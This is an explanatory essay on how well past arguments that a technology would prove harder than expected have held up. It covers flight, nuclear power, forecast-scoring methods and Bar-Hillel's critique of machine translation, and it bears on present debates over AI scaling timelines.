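# The track record of arguments that a technology will prove harder than expected

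## What does a "harder than expected" argument claim?

A harder-than-expected argument is an argument that a technology will arrive later than its promoters say because the problem involves difficulties they have not accounted for. Scientists, engineers and philosophers have made such arguments about flying machines, nuclear energy, computer translation, fusion power and self-driving cars. Some of these critics were right, and others were badly wrong. A critic can also be right about the date for the wrong reason, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reasoning.

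People now make this argument about transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many who expect it soon think it will come through scaling, which means improving AI models by increasing the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) used to train and run them. Critics answer that scaling will stop working before then, because intelligence contains something the promoters have overlooked. Nobody can yet check whether the critics are right, but we know how most older arguments of this kind turned out, so their record is some evidence of how far to trust the new one.

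The argument runs in three steps:

1. Promoters forecast that a technology will arrive by a certain date.
2. A critic names a difficulty that the forecast leaves out. This is the hidden complexity: missing knowledge, unknown physics, interacting causes or rare cases.
3. The critic concludes that the date is too early.

A "harder than expected" argument holds only if the difficulty is real, the promoters left it out of their estimate, and it affects the approach engineers end up taking. Critics often fail to address all three conditions. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that theories of AI progress rarely include enough detail for anyone to evaluate their assumptions. Someone who says only that AI is harder than people think has named no obstacle or date, so no later event could prove them wrong.

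### Delay, a missing idea, impossibility

Critics draw conclusions of very different strength, and each kind needs different evidence. The mildest is that the technology will come later than expected, by roughly the present methods. A stronger conclusion is that it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. The strongest is that nobody can ever build it.

One example of an argument for delay is a 2016 forecast by the bioinformatician Ari Allyn-Feuer. Several car companies had promised Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set conditions, by 2021. Allyn-Feuer wrote that such cars would be neither on the market nor close to it by then, because of the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to defeat a system that handles only typical ones. The evidence for such a claim is how often odd situations arise, how fast developers get through them, and whether the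 promised date leaves enough time. Allyn-Feuer did not have to show that anything was missing from the science. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) count the forecast as a success in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, though forecasters choose which old predictions to reprint, and Allyn-Feuer admits to others that did not work out.

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a man depended on an undiscovered idea, "some new metal or some new force". He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing surface by only four. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and the first successful one would carry nothing heavier than an insect. An argument of this kind has to show that no combination of what is already known will work, and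 Newcomb believed this had been shown. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911), about Harry Atwood's flight in a machine of metal, wood and canvas, quoted a passage in which Newcomb called the case against long-distance flight as complete as any demonstration of a physical fact could be. Newcomb's arithmetic about weight and surface is correct. But lift also rises with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can manage with proportionally less wing if it flies faster, and engine builders were getting more power out of each kilogram.

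A claim of impossibility needs a proof that covers every method. Newcomb's article gives the example of constructing a square equal in area to a given circle, an ancient problem that mathematicians eventually proved insoluble. But the proof covers only constructions made with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Newcomb also lists the ancient problem of trisecting an angle, which anyone can solve by putting two marks on the straightedge.

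Critics switch between these stronger and weaker claims, sometimes within a paragraph. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, made this complaint about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He found three separate claims in Dreyfus's writing: that machine intelligence has a limit somewhere, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. Papert pointed out that a limit somewhere has no bearing on research until somebody says where it is.

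### Why promoters undercount difficulty

Some reasons to expect promoters' dates to be too early apply to any technology. The best documented is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed in *Intuitive Prediction* that scientists and writers do this even after long experience of missing their own deadlines. People often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole cause.

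Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that planners look at the parts of the project in front of them and ignore how similar projects turned out. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are *n* possible independent mishaps, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Twenty possible mishaps at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one. Planners who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky advise asking how long such projects usually take. This means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case.

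Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, reports that about 80% of 2,062 capital investment projects fit the planning fallacy, with costs above the estimate and benefits below it. Most capital projects, however, repeat something people have built before, whereas a first fusion power station would not. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant record. They suggested that forecasters can sometimes get round this by predicting the percentage overrun, which is comparable across very different projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), which strongly favours forecasting from past cases, concedes that the method may miss outcomes outside all precedent. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to expect a later date than a promoter gives, but a poor guide to how much later.

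Dreyfus had a different explanation, which he called the first-step fallacy, a name he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this belief to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus was right that an early success does not show what lies between it and the goal, but that does not mean the goal is far away. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds and rose no higher than a tree, and eight years later Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York.

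Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI's promoters keep missing their predicted dates because of four fallacies. The missed predictions include Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would do any human work within twenty years and a 2016 headline forecast of ten million self-driving cars by 2020.

- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. This is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, and Mitchell finds it in press coverage that greeted the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI.
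- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. The reverse is often true, an observation that goes by the name of Moravec's paradox. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng still thought that machines could soon take over almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second.
- A program does what its label says. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" in 1976 for the habit of naming a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believing it. Mitchell extends the point to tests. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and a machine outscores people on it, newspapers report that machines read better than people.
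- Intelligence is all in the brain. On this view a machine needs the brain's computing capacity and the right software, and no body. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that the largest networks were a few orders of magnitude short of the brain's connections and that the hardware people would fix that.

The last item is the most relevant to scaling but also the least secure, because cognitive scientists still dispute whether thought depends on having a body. An assumption is not a fallacy merely because some researchers reject it. The list also doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive. In the April 2021 abstract, Mitchell included conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later.

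### Why critics undercount routes

Critics have their own characteristic error, which is to conclude that a technology is a long way off after correctly showing that the best known route to it fails. Then somebody finds a bypass, a route that avoids the obstacle the critics thought engineers had to overcome.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to nuclear reactions for useful power was talking "moonshine". The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains that the press report of his speech concerned bombarding nuclei with fast protons, and that speeding up the protons takes much more energy than the reactions release. Rutherford was right about protons. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report and thought instead of neutrons, which have no electric charge and so pass freely through matter until they strike a nucleus. If a nucleus released two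 neutrons whenever one struck it, the reaction would keep itself going. At first Szilard could not name a material that would behave this way. His first candidate, beryllium, did not work, and nobody discovered the fission of uranium until 1938. Physicists achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Rutherford had ruled out the routes that physicists could then describe, which was not enough to rule out nuclear power.

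Papert accused Dreyfus of the same mistake in a purer form. Dreyfus had worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check every entry in turn. But a program that keeps halving an alphabetical list can find one name among a million in about twenty comparisons. More generally, Papert charged that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus took the problem to be unsolvable. He added that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, and never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert's memo is an angry polemic. *AI prediction case study 2* judges Dreyfus's 1965 predictions much more favorably, finding them often right and for the right reasons, for instance about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. The two assessments are compatible, because Dreyfus could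 be right about why the programs of the day failed and still be wrong to conclude that every possible program would fail for the same reasons.

Even a careful critic can rule out only the routes to a technology that they have thought of. Philosophers of science discuss this as the problem of unconceived alternatives. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* examines Kyle Stanford's version, in which scientists who arrive at a theory by eliminating its rivals can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. There is experimental evidence of a related weakness. *Fault trees*, a study of diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches, found that people were quite insensitive to what a diagram left out. Because the experiments dealt with missing failures, they apply directly to promoters who forget obstacles. They apply to critics who forget solutions only by analogy,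 though the analogy is a natural one.

The economist Albert Hirschman (1967) argued in *The principle of the hiding hand* that people underestimate both the difficulty of a task and their own creativity, so that the two mistakes partly cancel. One of his examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan, which ran mainly on local bamboo. Some years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every 50 to 70 years. The mill's operators imported pulp, bought bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber and began trials of faster-growing plants. If Hirschman is right, a critic who corrects only the estimate of difficulty will forecast too late a date.

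Hirschman thought this cancelling was typical, but he had studied only eleven projects, and the paper mill later failed. In Flyvbjerg's much larger sample, only about a fifth of projects had benefits that exceeded expectations by more than their costs did. Lavagnon Ika, one of Flyvbjerg's critics, found the opposite in a survey of World Bank supervisors covering 161 projects, but the supervisors rated the projects from memory, and four of the seven points on the scale counted as success. Flyvbjerg's evidence is better because it uses measured costs and benefits.

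They are evidence about single projects, though, and a technology can arrive by any one of several routes, even if each route needs all its steps to work. The arithmetic that weakens a promoter's case can therefore weaken a critic's too. Twenty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes are seldom independent, since several may depend on the same material or idea, and routes that nobody has thought of can't be counted. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who multiply the chances of ten events to reach their figure of under 1%, warn against neglecting parallel paths and believe they have avoided that error.

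### Five cases

Past cases can show how large each error is in practice. Machine translation, fusion power, genomics, the board game Go and self-driving cars make a useful set because the sceptics did well in some of them and badly in others. Fusion researchers and car companies missed their early dates, while a program beat the best Go players sooner than most experts had expected. These five famous cases are not a random sample, so counting how often the sceptics were right would mean little, but the obstacles varied. Bar-Hillel thought that a translating machine would need general knowledge of the world. In fusion the obstacles were the physics of hot gas and the engineering around it. In genomics the obstacle was the number of causes that act together, in Go the number of possible positions, and in self-driving the events that each driver meets once in a lifetime.

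## How can such a forecast be scored?

A critic who says a technology will be late makes one claim about the date and another about the cause, and either can be right without the other. Each of the five cases therefore gets two verdicts. The timing verdict is whether the technology arrived when the critic said it would, judged against the rival forecast at the time. The reason verdict is whether the obstacle the critic named actually held the technology back.

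The rival forecast matters because both sides can be wrong. If a promoter says a technology will arrive within ten years, a sceptic says it never will, and it takes forty, both are wrong. A sceptic who had said "not for thirty years" would have been right.

Judging whether a forecast gave the right reason takes more work than checking its date, because it depends on what engineers actually struggled with. A critic might say that household robots will be late because they cannot see well enough. If they are late because the motors cost too much, the critic was right about the date but wrong about the reason. Rutherford was wrong about both. Neutrons gave physicists a way around the obstacle he named, so it did not delay them.

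Dreyfus's forecasts are harder to score because he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. His claims have held up well if read in that narrower sense, but computers now do many of the things he literally ruled out. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report weak but was impressed by its reasoning.

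### Fixing the target

Scoring a forecast as right or wrong requires first deciding what counts as the technology's arrival. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) uses flying cars as an example. Somebody had built one by 2010, so a forecast that they would exist by then came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. If the forecaster said only "flying cars by 2010", promoters can score the forecast as correct while critics score it as wrong.

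A good target for such a forecast is an event that a stranger could check, such as "a program beats a champion in an even match" or "a fusion plant sells power to the grid". Without one, each side tends to reinterpret the forecast in its own favour. Someone who promised fusion electricity can cite a laboratory record as success, and someone who said no program would ever beat a champion can decide after one does that the game never needed much intelligence.

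Many old forecasts are too vague to settle. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares two researchers who answered the same interviewer's question about it with different standards in mind, either of which a machine could meet without meeting the other. Pei Wang meant a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, while Nils Nilsson meant machines that could do around 80% of human jobs.

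Sometimes an argument contains no testable claim, and a scorer has to derive one from it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, warn against weakening or exaggerating the claim in the process. Their example is a mathematical argument that no intelligence can perform better than average in every possible circumstance. The argument is sound but forecasts almost nothing. Although it seems to rule out AI, it allows a program to beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

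### A worked example

We can score a forecast's timing more exactly if it gives probabilities. Suppose three people each give the chance that a certain machine will exist within 10, 20 and 30 years. One is an optimist, one is a sceptic, and one is a firm sceptic who thinks the machine is close to impossible. The machine arrives in year 24.

| Forecaster | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 30 | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to zero is better) |
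|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0.298 | −1.90 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 20% | 40% | 0.134 | −1.61 |
| Firm sceptic | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0.301 | −3.91 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the machine had arrived by that date and 0 if it had not. The outcomes were 0, 0 and 1, so the optimist scores (0.50² + 0.80² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.298 and the sceptic scores (0.05² + 0.20² + 0.60²) / 3 = 0.134. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the optimist's score but worse than the sceptic's.

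The log score used here is the natural logarithm of the probability each person gave to the period in which the machine arrived. The optimist gave that period, years 20 to 30, a 15% chance (95% minus 80%), the sceptic gave it 20%, and the firm sceptic 2%. The sceptic therefore scores slightly better than the optimist, and the firm sceptic scores far worse than both, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Both scoring rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

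The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of rule. If only year 30 counted, the optimist would beat the sceptic with a score of 0.0025 against 0.36. The forecasters therefore have to agree in advance on the dates as well as the target.

If a technology arrives before 2050, it immediately proves "by 2050" right and "not before 2050" wrong, but neither forecast can be settled the other way until 2050. Counting only the forecasts already settled therefore makes optimists look more accurate than they are. One remedy is to wait, and then compare forecasts that had the same due date. Another is to ask for predictions at many dates and score each as it falls due. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions in January 2018 with dates running to 2050. In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) scored the first year without editing the original post, and planned to do the same every January.

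### What studies of many forecasts found

Past forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so researchers who score many old forecasts usually count hits. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did this for about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's time span in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. These percentages understate the drop in accuracy, because the window grows with the time span, from three years for a five-year forecast to twelve years for a twenty-year one.

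A study of military technology seems to contradict this. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists and technologists rated each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensing and command systems, averaged 0.87, and those about physical things, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

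The two studies used different criteria for success. Kott and Perconti's judges counted a technology as available if anyone, anywhere, had a tested prototype, had put it on sale or was using it experimentally by 2020. They would count a weapon that appeared in 2001 as a success, while Fye and colleagues would have marked the same forecast as far too early or too late. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extrapolating a trend, were best at predicting when. The lower success rates are the relevant ones for judging timing. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasts' original caveats. They scored the forecasts before 2020, so they may have missed a few technologies that became available between the scoring and the deadline.

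The longest test covers 33 years. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications to be good, and under 50% in every other field. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business, and its lowest to human hibernation for hours or days. Albright attributes the success in computing to trends in cost and capability that were already steady by 1967.

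The panel judged about 45% of the hundred forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95% to be accurate, which would make them hugely overconfident. But he adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were.

All these studies measure how often forecasters were right, but not whether sceptics did better than promoters on the same question. Kott and Perconti list both a forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms and one that an aircraft's laser would be able to destroy other aircraft, but they chose not to compare the forecasters.

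### Too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Mullins, who led a follow-up study, found the same in 435 longer-range forecasts about technology, economics, population and other subjects. These findings seem to count against the view that promoters are always too early.

A researcher can measure the gap between a forecast date and an arrival date only if the technology has arrived. Human hibernation was forecast for 2000, which was plainly too early, but it is left out of the average because it still hasn't happened. On Kahn and Wiener's list, where every item had the same deadline, most of the misses were innovations that had not happened in time. The economist John Kay read their forecasts in the same way. In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), he argued that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace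 of change forward would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Technologies that nobody forecast are also left out, because they don't appear on any list, and Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

When a technology does arrive, the forecast date is about as likely to have been too late as too early, so sceptics who add years to every date risk overcorrecting. Promoters risk overconfidence, because many forecast technologies arrive late or not at all.

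Sceptical forecasts are also hard to score in this kind of study. One that Mullins collected was that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It was correct, but it gave no arrival date, so its error in years cannot be calculated. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, points out that the data nevertheless include many such forecasts with an error of zero, and advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

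### Past predictions of AI

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions partly supported the common joke that AI is always twenty years away, since 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which did not support another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

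The experts' predictions differed by fifty years or more, and as a group they closely resembled both the non-experts' predictions and the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using such a date should greatly widen the uncertainty around it. The disagreement alone supports that conclusion, because when predicted dates are spread over a century, most must be wrong by decades. The comparisons between groups are weaker evidence. AI Impacts reports that errors in the analysis have put the similarity between experts and non-experts in doubt, and long-range predictions had little chance of being counted as failures because a prediction can fail only after its date has passed.

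Some people go further and argue that because AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, today's forecasts should be later. Muehlhauser examined the history and found only one real peak of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied the rules of one narrow field. Even during the peak, many computer scientists were unconvinced. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

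One failed wave is weak evidence of a pattern. A better reason to discount optimistic AI forecasts is that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and early dates are more likely to be published. In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that drawing on an optimistic group could make the median prediction about two decades earlier, and that using volunteered statements instead of surveys could shift it by less than a decade. The history of hype is a good reason to distrust a confident date. But those guesses concerned forecasts that looked decades ahead, so they don't justify adding a fixed number of years to every forecast, including forecasts about next year.

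### Famous mistakes

The best-known evidence against sceptics is a few embarrassing denials. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both use them to argue that a leading expert's confident dismissal of a technology should not reassure anyone. Besides Rutherford, they cite Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and produced the first one three years later. They also cite Wilbur Wright, who in 1901 told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years.

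Michael Aird largely shares Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky's conclusion about technology forecasting, but he replied that their historical cases support it less clearly than they suggest. When a colleague asked Enrico Fermi what he meant by calling a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", he said about 10%. Events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so only a larger set of Fermi's forecasts could show whether he was badly calibrated. Wilbur Wright is said to have predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The evidence for this is his own recollection, in 1908, of a private remark.

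Ord says Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, which makes the forecast look very unlucky. Aird points out that the speech itself prompted the idea, that Szilard may not have had it the next day, and that Rutherford may have been playing down a danger instead of stating his real opinion. The first point is a weak defense, because a forecast that prompts its own refutation is still wrong. It matters more that Rutherford was talking about useful power. The first nuclear plant to supply a grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened in 1954, 21 years after the speech. That is still a bad miss for a flat dismissal, but not as bad as being proved wrong overnight.

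Aird's main objection is that the examples are selected. Someone who searches the history of technology for experts who were badly wrong will find a few, whether experts are usually wrong or almost always right. Aird judges that finding these examples is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore close to 1, so the examples should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often experts err. One reply is that the examples still set a minimum. If flight and nuclear energy are among the hundred most important technologies, at least 2% of that group surprised leading experts. That is enough to refute anyone who treats an expert's denial as proof, which was most of what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to do.

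Lists of failed promises have the same weakness. Critics of AI often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine in which the pioneer Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and that the article was carelessly written, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 is genuine, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. His forecast still failed as a technical prediction, but the usual short quotation makes it sound more extreme than it was.

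Selection affects machine translation, fusion, genomics, Go and self-driving cars too. People remember these cases because each involved a bold forecast and what followed made a good story. Few writers cover a technology that arrived roughly when expected, or one like human hibernation, where the doubters were right but the outcome attracted little attention. A list like Kahn and Wiener's, fixed before anyone knew the results, is a better guide to how often forecasters are right. The five cases are more useful for the reason verdict, because their histories are detailed enough to show whether engineers ran into the obstacle a sceptic named, and whether they solved it or found a way round it.

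## Was machine translation as hard as Bar-Hillel said?

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, director of natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent some two hundred acquaintances a memorandum about translating by computer. Weaver argued that anyone who can see the *N* words on either side of an ambiguous word can tell what it means, provided *N* is large enough. A study by Abraham Kaplan for the Rand Corporation soon suggested that *N* could be small. Bar-Hillel reported in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951) that Kaplan had found that two words on each side removed nearly all the ambiguity that could be removed.

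The public first saw a machine translate on 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian fed in Russian sentences on punched cards, and a computer printed them in English. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a system with 250 stems and endings and six rules of grammar. Researchers from IBM and Georgetown University had prepared more than sixty sentences, mostly short statements about chemistry such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". The program dealt with ambiguity by rule. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle, and the program chose between them by checking the ending.

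Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating in important areas of several languages. He also predicted that 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. But he warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. Newspapers were less careful, and Hutchins quotes one report that electronic brains would be translating all languages within a few years.

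In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, then at MIT, was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that in 1958 the field spent about $3 million and employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. That autumn he toured most of the main American research groups, and he published his conclusions as *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He wrote that early progress had led many researchers to feel that a working system was just around the corner, and he thought this was an illusion.

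### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's with nobody correcting it, was not feasible. He made his case in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a very short story. In it, a small boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the story then says, "The box was in the pen."

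In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", the word "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose between the two meanings. English readers choose the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

Reading more of the neighbouring words, as Weaver proposed, does not help, because the text does not contain the deciding fact. Readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. A program could search the whole paragraph, or a whole book, without finding the relative sizes of pens and boxes. Bar-Hillel accepted that enough context settles the meaning for an intelligent reader, but he thought Weaver was wrong to assume that it would do the same for a computer.

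A program that goes only by which words appear together might choose the right meaning of *pen* when a sentence mentions toys, because toys often turn up near playpens, but it can't handle another example in the appendix. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, but *pen* means something different in each. The program must give the same answer both times, so it gets one of them wrong.

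Whenever Bar-Hillel presented the argument, his colleagues first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all in memory. He allowed that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the situations where a person would.

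This is the weakest step in the argument. Because the number of facts is unlimited, a machine could not hold them all as a list, but by Bar-Hillel's own account people don't either. The remaining support is that nobody in 1960 knew how to do it, which is a good reason to expect a long delay but not much reason to expect permanent failure. Bar-Hillel drew both conclusions. In the appendix to his survey, he says that such translation is out of the question "for the foreseeable future", while in the main text he calls it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

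### The last 20%

The argument applies even if such sentences are rare. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often they occurred, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they appear even occasionally, a person has to check the output. Critics of self-driving cars later made a similar argument about rare events on the road.

Bar-Hillel also thought that his colleagues were overestimating their progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have enough alternative meanings to allow tens of thousands of English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four, only 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 versions remain, which makes the work look more than 99% done. But a fifth of the words are still unresolved, and the easy methods have already failed on them.

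Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy", a name he took from earlier writers on translation. The fallacy is to expect the last 20% of a job to take a quarter of the effort already spent on the first 80%. He said that in translation the last 20% would take many times that effort, and that a few percent could never be done.

### What he recommended, and what he ruled out

Bar-Hillel wanted computers to help human translators. The machine would translate what it could, a human editor would finish the translation, and engineers would gradually shift more of the work to the machine. He thought commercial translation centres that worked this way had a serious chance of becoming a reality with existing computers or those due within a few years.

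Bar-Hillel was much more hostile to programs that guess. Some groups were willing to print the most frequent meaning of each ambiguous word and accept that a small share of the results, which people in the field called "5%", would be wrong. Bar-Hillel objected that the output would read smoothly, so readers would have no warning of where the mistakes were. He wanted the machine to show the editor several possible meanings and never choose between them on frequency alone, even if the frequencies were reliable. He thought the enthusiasm for statistics was left over from the early 1950s, and he doubted that anyone could gather good enough word counts cheaply.

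That advice ruled out the approach that eventually worked, though he had partly described it himself. In 1951 Bar-Hillel wrote that a machine could resolve ambiguities if it knew how often words occur in sequence, or if it had a "learning" organ. He considered both impractical because the possible pairs of German words alone probably ran into the billions and learning machines were still rudimentary. In 1960, writing about the MIT group, he said that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would ever translate consistently well. But in the appendix on the pen, he does not consider whether a machine could learn the encyclopedic knowledge that nobody could write out for it.

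### Collapse and recovery

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American agencies that funded the research, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. When the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, editors had to correct them, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. This counted against Dostert's forecast, but also against Bar-Hillel, who had expected a machine working with an editor to be competitive soon.

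American funding for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade. This makes it harder to judge whether Bar-Hillel was right about timing, because a pessimistic forecast can come true by discouraging funders. But the cuts probably explain only a small part of the delay. Researchers in Canada, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union kept working, and they did not produce fully automatic high-quality translation either. The later methods needed huge collections of digital text and computers fast enough to learn from them, and no one had either yet.

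In the late 1980s researchers at IBM returned to statistical methods. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French, and had a program estimate how often each word in one language corresponds to each word in the other. To translate a French sentence, the program searched for the most probable English sentence, given those estimates and which word sequences are common in English. No linguist had to write the rules. But these programs used only a few neighbouring words at a time, so a fact about the sizes of objects could seldom affect the result.

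Neural networks replaced them in the mid-2010s. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, which it recalculates based on the other words in the sentence and their order. The word *pen* can therefore get different numbers in the two inkstand sentences. During training, the network predicts a human translation one word at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the correct words more probable.

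Large language models learn in much the same way, but mostly from ordinary text, by predicting what comes next. Few writers state that a playpen is bigger than a toy box, but they do write about toddlers climbing out of playpens and about pens in shirt pockets. A model predicts such sentences better if its parameters reflect which things fit inside which, so training tends to build that knowledge into the model without anyone entering it as a fact.

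This also answers the point about the eight chairs. A trained model uses a finite set of parameters to compute answers as needed, rather than storing every true statement about chairs. That is roughly what Bar-Hillel said people do.

### Have machines caught up with human translators?

In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers soon found that the result depended on judging one sentence at a time. When professional translators compared whole documents, they preferred the human versions.

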